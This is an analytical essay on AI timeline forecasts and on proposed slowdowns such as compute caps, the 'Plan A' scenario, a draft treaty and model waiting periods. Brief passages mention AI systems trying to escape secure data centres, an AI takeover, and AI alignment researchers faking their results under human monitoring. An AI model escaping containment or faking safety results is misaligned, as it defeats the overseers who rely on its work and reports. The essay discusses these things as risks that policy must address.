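| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; better coding agents |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New estimates from coding uplift and revenue |
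| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The change in the last row is bigger than it looks, because a superhuman AI researcher is harder to build than an automated coder. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of one before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030.

Much of the new evidence comes from Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than such forecasts predict. Both companies' figures could be accurate, since Anthropic may have sped up more than OpenAI. But a forecast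 about automating research should probably give more weight to real research tasks than to benchmarks, and OpenAI has published more data on such tasks than Anthropic has.

### What the condition leaves out

Neither a new policy nor a change in the number of safety researchers prompted any of the four revisions. That is little evidence about whether either matters, because the forecast is conditional. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They had stated a similar condition in August, explaining that their dates were for AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. Until then they had been unclear, because their documentation implied that they allowed for government intervention while some of them assumed there would be none.

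A forecast with this condition can't move when a slowdown becomes more likely. To get the chance that the milestone will really arrive by the end of 2027, one also needs the chance of a slowdown and an idea of what it would do:

$$P(M) = P(M \mid \text{no slowdown})\,P(\text{no slowdown}) + P(M \mid \text{slowdown})\,P(\text{slowdown})$$

Suppose the chance of the milestone is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one. The overall chance is then 47.5% if the chance of a slowdown is 25%, and 35% if it is 50%. Lifland and colleagues forecast only the chance without a slowdown. They evidently believe that a slowdown could work, because they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, but a forecast that assumes no slowdown doesn't show how much time they think one would gain.

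It is also unclear what would count as a slowdown. Anthropic deliberately delayed pretraining by six weeks, which may not be substantial. A collapse in AI investment would slow AI substantially without anyone intending it to. The December version of the model already allows for slower compute growth when investment, chips or energy run short, so the forecasts depend on how much companies decide to spend, but they leave out decisions to slow down deliberately.

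Forecasters have a good reason to separate the date they expect from what they assume about policy. A forecast of 2027 might frighten governments into acting, which would delay the milestone. The drawback of separating them is that after a long pause, nobody could tell whether the original date had been right.

### Later dates from other forecasters

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the AI Futures Project has gone slightly too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He uses the same milestone and much the same evidence, so the disagreement is real but small. He also says the dates become later if companies or governments pace or pause development.

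The disagreement with larger panels is much wider. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey on when AI will outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events.

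Those dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, to which both groups gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the dates are later. Experts gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065 if it arrives this century, which works out to 40% and 60% overall. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% around 2057, although combining medians like this is only approximate.

The difference in milestones explains part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. A superhuman AI researcher only has to do AI research, while the panel's AI has to handle law, accounting and every other desk job. But the AI Futures Project's second milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, is about as broad as the panel's and requires more skill. The project gives it a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, while the panel's experts gave theirs only about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel's AI also has to be on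 sale and affordable, and most panellists have to agree that it exists, but these requirements would more plausibly add a few years than twenty. Most of the gap must come from different beliefs about how fast AI will advance.

Some of it may come from timing and policy. The panel answered half a year before METR's report. Its question didn't specify any assumption about slowdowns, so panellists who expected strict regulation could account for it in their dates, though nobody knows how many did.

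Experts' answers also depend heavily on wording. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest results of a survey of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. The survey asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, researchers gave even odds of this happening by 2061. In 2023 they gave 2047, and in December 2024 they gave 2042. But when the same 2024 survey asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. The two questions sound nearly the same, but the answers are 56 years apart, more than twice the gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

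### How well the panels have done so far

Recent results suggest that the panels have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

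The spring 2026 panel may again be underestimating the pace of AI progress. Its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2030. While the survey was still open, METR measured an 80% time horizon of just over three hours. If that doubles every 4.3 months, as the 50% time horizon has, it will reach eight hours in about half a year.

But most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, as Todd also points out. Panels may therefore be better at judging when AI will transform the world than when it will be able to. The Forecasting Research Institute asked more directly about AI's effect on the world, using a scale of how much technologies change society. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, which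 is fairly close to the rough definition of transformative AI. The same panel's answers imply only a 20% chance of reaching its AGI milestone by 2039, so some experts seem to think that AI could transform the world without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

### Forecasts under different conditions

The most direct way to learn whether forecasters think a policy would change the date of transformative AI is to ask them for the date twice, once assuming the policy and once without it. Several surveys include conditional questions, but not this exact comparison.

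Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a survey in which economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted economic growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Because the survey specified the speed of AI progress, the answers are about its effects. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI research would speed up under several hypotheticals. They wanted to learn how to interpret tests of AI's research ability.

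An MIT study did vary its assumptions about policy. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030. They put the chance above 10% for 18 of the 24, but for only five if cost-effective precautions were taken. Experts can evidently estimate outcomes with and without a policy, but these estimates concern harm, not the date of any AI milestone.

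None of these surveys gives dates for AI with and without regulation, a pause or a crash. The spring 2026 panel came closer when it asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but it listed obstacles without giving dates with and without each one. For an investment slowdown, the nearest equivalent is the four-year delay that Whitfill and colleagues calculated from OpenAI's spending plans.

None of these forecasts varies the number of safety researchers either, so they provide no evidence on whether experts think that number has a large or negligible effect on the date. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are especially uninformative because they assume no slowdown. If safety researchers delay AI mainly by persuading companies and governments to slow down, that assumption excludes most of their effect. Doubling the field could raise the chance of a year-long pause from 10% to 40% without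 changing the project's forecast of 2027.

### What expert judgement can show about causes

Forecasters revise their dates when they learn something about how fast AI is advancing, even if that information has no effect on the speed. The AI Futures Project changed its dates by years because of METR's report, although the report didn't change the speed of AI progress. Such revisions are better evidence of which measurements forecasters trust than of what drives AI progress.

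Even a pair of conditional forecasts could mislead, because governments are more likely to impose a pause when powerful AI is close. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast path that reaches a milestone in 2028 or a slow path that reaches it in 2040. A pause would add two years on either path. Governments would impose one with a probability of 80% on the fast path and 10% on the slow one. A forecaster who reasons correctly then gives these average dates:

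| Condition | Chance of being on the fast path | Average date |
|---|---|---|
| Governments impose a pause | 89% | 2031 |
| Governments impose no pause | 18% | 2038 |

The pause delays the milestone by two years but seems to bring it forward by more than six. This is not a forecasting mistake, because learning that a pause happened is a sign that AI was close, and that sign shifts the expected date by more than the delay does.

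The same problem would affect a question about the safety workforce, which probably grows faster when AI is advancing quickly. A survey could avoid it by asking about a change unrelated to how close transformative AI is. For example, it could ask when forecasters would expect transformative AI if a court blocked all large training runs for a year, or if a donor doubled the size of the safety field tomorrow for personal reasons. The answers would still be opinions, but they would be opinions about how the change would affect the date.

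## How much time an agreed slowdown could add

Forecasters have said little about how far a slowdown would move their dates, but several people who want a slowdown have written detailed plans for one. The plans show what governments and companies could achieve if they agreed to slow down and kept to it, not what they will do. Rodriguez and Cox report that the people behind the most ambitious plan give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

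### What a cap on compute would do

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve 3.5-fold, the estimate of Whitfill and colleagues. Effective compute then grows 17.5-fold a year, and a milestone that needs 100 times today's effective compute is

$$\frac{\log 100}{\log 17.5} \approx 1.6 \text{ years}$$

away. If governments froze training compute at its present level, better methods would have to supply the whole gain, which would take

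$$\frac{\log 100}{\log 3.5} \approx 3.7 \text{ years}$$

The freeze therefore gains about two years. A looser or stricter cap gives the following results.

| Training compute | Time to a 100-fold gain | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Grows fivefold a year | 1.6 years | |
| Doubles every year | 2.4 years | 9 months |
| Stays at today's level | 3.7 years | 2.1 years |
| Falls to a tenth and stays there | 5.5 years | 3.9 years |

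Methods would probably improve more slowly without new chips for experiments. Suppose that with a fixed amount of experimental compute, every tenfold gain in efficiency halves the speed of further progress. A 100-fold gain would then take about eight years instead of 3.7. AI systems that do research would shorten that time, because better methods would let the same chips run more of these systems.

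The trend may slow even without a cap. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time it takes to build the next one. A company on OpenAI's path would then have a trillion dollars' worth of compute in about 2035 instead of 2030. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for a while if companies gave them a larger share of their chips. But if compute growth slows anyway, a cap gains less time than the table suggests.

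### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) calls the scenario's central agreement a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries move towards superintelligence slowly and openly.

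Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the two governments would enforce a slowdown without trusting each other. They would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few factories can make them. They would trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, and move them into data centres that the other side's inspectors could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The equipment for monitoring what the chips are doing doesn't exist yet and would take one to two years to develop.

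The governments would also set a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would hold it at about the level of the most brilliant people. AI systems at that level would then work on alignment for several years, inside data centres secure enough to contain them even if they tried to escape.

Plan A delays superintelligence by limiting software improvements and what companies may build with their chips, not by making chips scarce. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, total compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

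Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years but transformative AI by perhaps three. Rodriguez and Cox note that the economy in the scenario grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, which is transformative AI by the usual definitions.

### Why Plan A stops at ten years

The AI Futures Project expects the agreement to weaken over time, so it doesn't aim for a longer delay. Astral Codex Ten cites arms control as a precedent. START and its successor, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and methods also keep improving, so a university's computers might one day be enough to train a dangerous AI.

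The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors would miss would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. A simpler calculation by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, gives less time. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, a secret project with 10% of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Applying the same calculation to 1.5% gives four years.

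The two results are for different events, since Carlsmith's project only catches up with a leader that has stopped. A project with so few chips could also run only a few experiments, so its methods would probably improve more slowly. Still, four years is much less than a decade, and the decade estimate depends on slow progress by researchers working in secret.

Forethought's main objection is that the plan becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the agreement broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040. The world would have gained years to prepare but lost nearly all its time to react, and Larsen and colleagues thought the last stretch before transformative AI was the most valuable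 for safety research.

To deter cheating, each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them under the plan, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out such an attack. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own and much of its economy, which by then would depend on AI. A president who hesitated for a few days might act too late.

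Forethought would rather start by freezing the number of chips and letting methods advance slowly, because governments could always add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy chips they already had. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter who had worked on the scenario for months preferred a similar plan and thought that heavy limits on compute could gain 15 to 30 years by themselves. That is far longer than the delays in the table above, but possible. If progress in methods slows as in the eight-year example, 15 to 30 years without new chips would still multiply effective compute by about 500 to 4,000. The estimate is reasonable if superintelligence needs an increase that large, but much too long if it needs only 100 times today's effective compute.

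Another commenter objected that neither version stops researchers from discovering and publishing a much more efficient way for machines to learn. Others replied that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of compute, and that Plan A is meant to slow such research. If that estimate is right, limiting chips also limits most research, but a single discovery from the other 10% could end the slowdown early.

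Negotiating the limits could be as hard as enforcing them. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* points out that the scenario also limits robot and chip growth to fourfold a year and that there is no obvious way to divide this allowance among countries. Giving each country the same number per person would reduce China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to limits based on what each country already has.

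### A treaty that stops larger training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a complete halt to progress towards superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. Their draft treaty sets limits on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

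- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without asking.

The upper limit is low enough that it would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using existing models. Intelligence agencies would help find chips by looking at sales, electricity use and whistleblower reports, and inspectors would check whether chips in the monitored data centres were running old models or training new ones. An executive council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their projects if necessary.

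A limit on training runs would become less effective if training methods kept improving. If efficiency rose 3.5-fold a year, a legal run would produce a model as good as R1 after about 13 months. If the largest runs used 10²⁷ operations when the treaty took effect, legal runs would produce equally capable models in five and a half years at that rate, or in three years if efficiency rose tenfold a year. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose banning research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would enforce that ban partly by interviewing researchers, which is much less reliable than counting chips.

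With the research ban, the halt could last for decades, because it continues until developers can build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues think the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will is missing. They estimate that a weaker version, a pause by the United States alone, might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did.

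### A waiting period for each new model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He wants AI's benefits, believes companies can build it safely, and fears that authoritarian states would build it first. In reply, thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Presumably he would not, since only one of his three reasons depends on other countries continuing to develop AI.

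Amodei's alternative is a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would extend Anthropic's 14-day rule to every company and require a longer wait, 60 to 90 days, before a new model may help build the next one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

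Under the assumptions used for the 14-day rule, each wait would currently lose 10 to 15 days of progress if the new model makes research 20% faster, and 30 to 45 days if it doubles research speed.

The rule would matter far more if AI could build its own successor quickly. If each model needed only ten days to produce a better one, ten generations would take about three months without the rule and between 1.9 and 2.7 years with it. That is as much time as a freeze on compute gains in the first example, even though this rule doesn't limit how many chips companies can buy. But companies could reduce the delay by making fewer, larger improvements, or by letting the old model work on the next one during the wait. The law would also have to define "new model", since a company could otherwise improve an existing one a little every day.

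### If the United States slows down alone

A speed limit in American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei wrote in his first essay, in a passage Qian quotes, that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian countries. ChinaTalk is more optimistic and concludes that the United States could slow its own companies without an agreement and probably stay ahead, because Chinese developers depend so much on following those companies.

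ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who meets less wind by riding behind the leader. They train on American models' outputs, buy datasets and training environments a few months later for a fraction of the original price, and learn which ideas are worth trying. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American companies slowed down, Chinese labs would get less of this help.

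A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let the American lead be *L* months. American companies slow to a fraction *s* of their normal speed, and Chinese ones move at a fraction *c* of that same speed. China draws level after *L*/(*c* − *s*) months, and by then the frontier has slipped by

$$\frac{L(1-s)}{c-s}$$

If the United States leads by seven months and China continues at full speed (*c* = 1), slowing American companies to any speed *s* below full speed adds a delay of seven months, which is Amodei's rule. If American companies go at half speed and China slows to three-quarters speed because it has nothing to copy, the lead lasts 28 months and the delay is 14 months. If China slows down as much as the United States does, the lead never runs out. Nobody has measured *c*, and it would probably rise as Chinese labs got used to working without a leader.

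The AI Futures Project is one of several groups with a plan for pacing in the United States. ChinaTalk divides such proposals roughly into two kinds, limits on what companies may use to develop AI and longer waits before release. Limits on compute or on AI that does AI research would reduce the American lead. Capability depends on multiples of compute, so if American companies gave up half their compute, they would fall back by only about three months at the growth rates used above. Waiting an extra six months before each release might not reduce the lead at all, because Chinese labs would get the models they learn from six months later too. But it would also do little to delay transformative AI, since American research would continue in private.

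American law is the main obstacle to either. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that President Trump opposes pacing and binding rules on AI. Congress can override his veto with 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. After the November elections Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if all of them voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Public opinion is not an obstacle, since Wiblin reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

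### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the race to superintelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. If that is right, a slowdown needs an agreement with strong enforcement. Carlsmith argues that the race may instead be a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to, and defects only out of fear that the other will defect.

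In his example, each country thinks there is a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if its rival does. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%. Whether a country rushes then depends on how much it minds living in a world its rival leads. Suppose a country values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5, a world with shared leadership at 0.75 and extinction at 0. If both rush, each is equally likely to win. Multiplying each value by the chance of survival gives the following payoffs for one country.

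| | Rival slows down | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country slows down | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Each country does best by matching its rival, whether the rival slows down or rushes. With these values, a country should slow down if it thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. Inspectors can raise that probability, so they are useful even if they can't punish anybody. Carlsmith adds that predictions of a race can be self-fulfilling, since a government that is certain its rival will cheat has a strong reason to cheat first.

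The example turns back into a prisoner's dilemma if a country considers its rival's victory almost as bad as extinction. If it values a world led by the rival at less than about 0.11, rushing is better in both columns. The same happens if slowing down doesn't make AI much safer. If it cut the risk of extinction only to 40%, slowing down together would be worth 0.45 in the first example, and each country would gain by rushing ahead.

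Carlsmith also describes a worse case, in which a leader who doesn't believe that AI could cause extinction rushes regardless and doesn't want an agreement. That seems closer to the US government's current position than either game, though the White House has begun to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Power, rivals and bad regulation

Carlsmith supports slowing down if safety requires it, but he worries most that it would concentrate power. A national regulator can approve an AI system without building one, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. Rival states have no neutral body to do this. Governments might therefore merge AI development into one international project, or one country might become strong enough to impose limits on all the others. Either could leave very few people in control of superintelligence. Checking for secret research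 would also require surveillance that he finds much more frightening than tracking chips.

He also worries that democracies would give up their lead to authoritarian states. Before an international body could approve a new American model, it would have to study how the model works, and its Chinese members could pass on what they learned. Plan A openly accepts this drawback, and would have companies reveal everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Forethought calculates that China would have more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, compared with a tenth under chip holdings before the deal. If the agreement then collapsed and nobody destroyed any data centres, China would be in a far better position to win than it is now. Forethought therefore wants a version that keeps the present balance, although it thinks Plan A reduces the risk of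 an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

The Institute for Progress has a more ordinary worry, that governments would regulate badly. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, its researchers Fist and Khan find good evidence that companies are close to automating AI research, but less evidence that this will greatly speed up AI or cause severe harm. They would therefore accept only measures that do little harm if the danger turns out to be small, that don't put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage, and that don't create a regulator that a few companies could capture. Plan A and the draft treaty would clearly fail the first condition.

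A slowdown also delays whatever good AI would do. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year and that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both the deaths and this risk, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily lower the risk by enough, but he is less sure about later decades.

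### Technologies that societies have restrained

People have held back valuable technologies before, although the usual objection to all these plans is that nobody can. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, collected examples in her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. American regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Countries have held back nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering. Hardly anyone tries to clone or genetically improve people, although no treaty forbids it in every country.

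These cases show that restraint can last for decades and doesn't always need a world government, but they apply only partly to AI. Human cloning offered no quick advantage, as Barnett and colleagues argued, and no company was earning tens of billions of dollars from it when scientists rejected it. Nuclear power was valuable, but the countries that held it back could burn coal and gas instead, and others kept building reactors. A government that gives up a lead in AI has no such substitute, at least if it believes the lead decides which country is strongest.

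The 1974 pause in genetic engineering is a closer precedent for pacing AI. Leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and nearly everyone complied. The researchers used the pause to write safety rules, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under those rules. But the pause lasted less than a year, and the field was small, mostly academic and not yet in commercial competition.

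Weapons treaties are the best comparison for an agreement between rivals, and their record is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Nuclear treaties worked better because missiles and enrichment plants are hard to hide. AI chips are also hard to hide, but research on algorithms, like research on biological weapons, is easier to conceal. History therefore supports a few years of limits on compute more than a decades-long ban on research.

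### Who would use the time

In Plan A, AI systems do nearly all the alignment research, and Astral Codex Ten expects them to put in tens of billions of researcher-years. Today's 1,100 safety researchers would contribute 11,000 researcher-years in a decade, about a millionth as much. But people have to decide whether the first of these AI systems are honest enough to be given the work. If the systems fake their results, adding more of them will only produce more false results. The number of safety researchers matters most at this early stage, when they have to test and monitor the AI systems and try to break the data centres' security.

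Under the draft treaty, people would do much more of the work, because developers couldn't train the more capable AI systems that Plan A relies on. Researchers could study existing models, possibly for decades. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, and he considers research by AI systems the main purpose of any slowdown. He therefore disagrees with people who want the field to drop technical work and campaign for a halt. Some supporters of a halt would instead use the time to make people more intelligent, but one of Plan A's writers doubted that this could work for most people within 30 years.

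Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is too short for new research programmes, so its usefulness depends on the staff that companies already have. Safety teams could use the time to test a model, fix some of its faults and let embedded evaluators check the result. A company with few safety researchers could do little of this work.

A delay would have some use even without any safety researchers, because governments could prepare for unemployment and companies could improve their security. But it would do little to reduce the risk that AI systems pursue the wrong goals, so it would probably fail Carlsmith's test of whether each year of delay does more good than harm. Having no safety researchers would also weaken the case for an agreement, since in Carlsmith's game countries have a reason to slow down together only if the time makes AI much safer. So the amount of safety work that people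 can do during a slowdown affects whether governments want one.

Safety researchers also make slowdowns more likely by designing them. Small groups within the field wrote Plan A and the draft treaty, and someone still has to invent the equipment for monitoring chips. With five years left and 1,100 people in the field, a person who raised the chance of a ten-year delay by 0.05 percentage points would add as much research time as an average researcher produces in those five years. Most researchers will never get such an opportunity, and the AI Futures Project could not have created one by hiring more people if no government was willing to listen.
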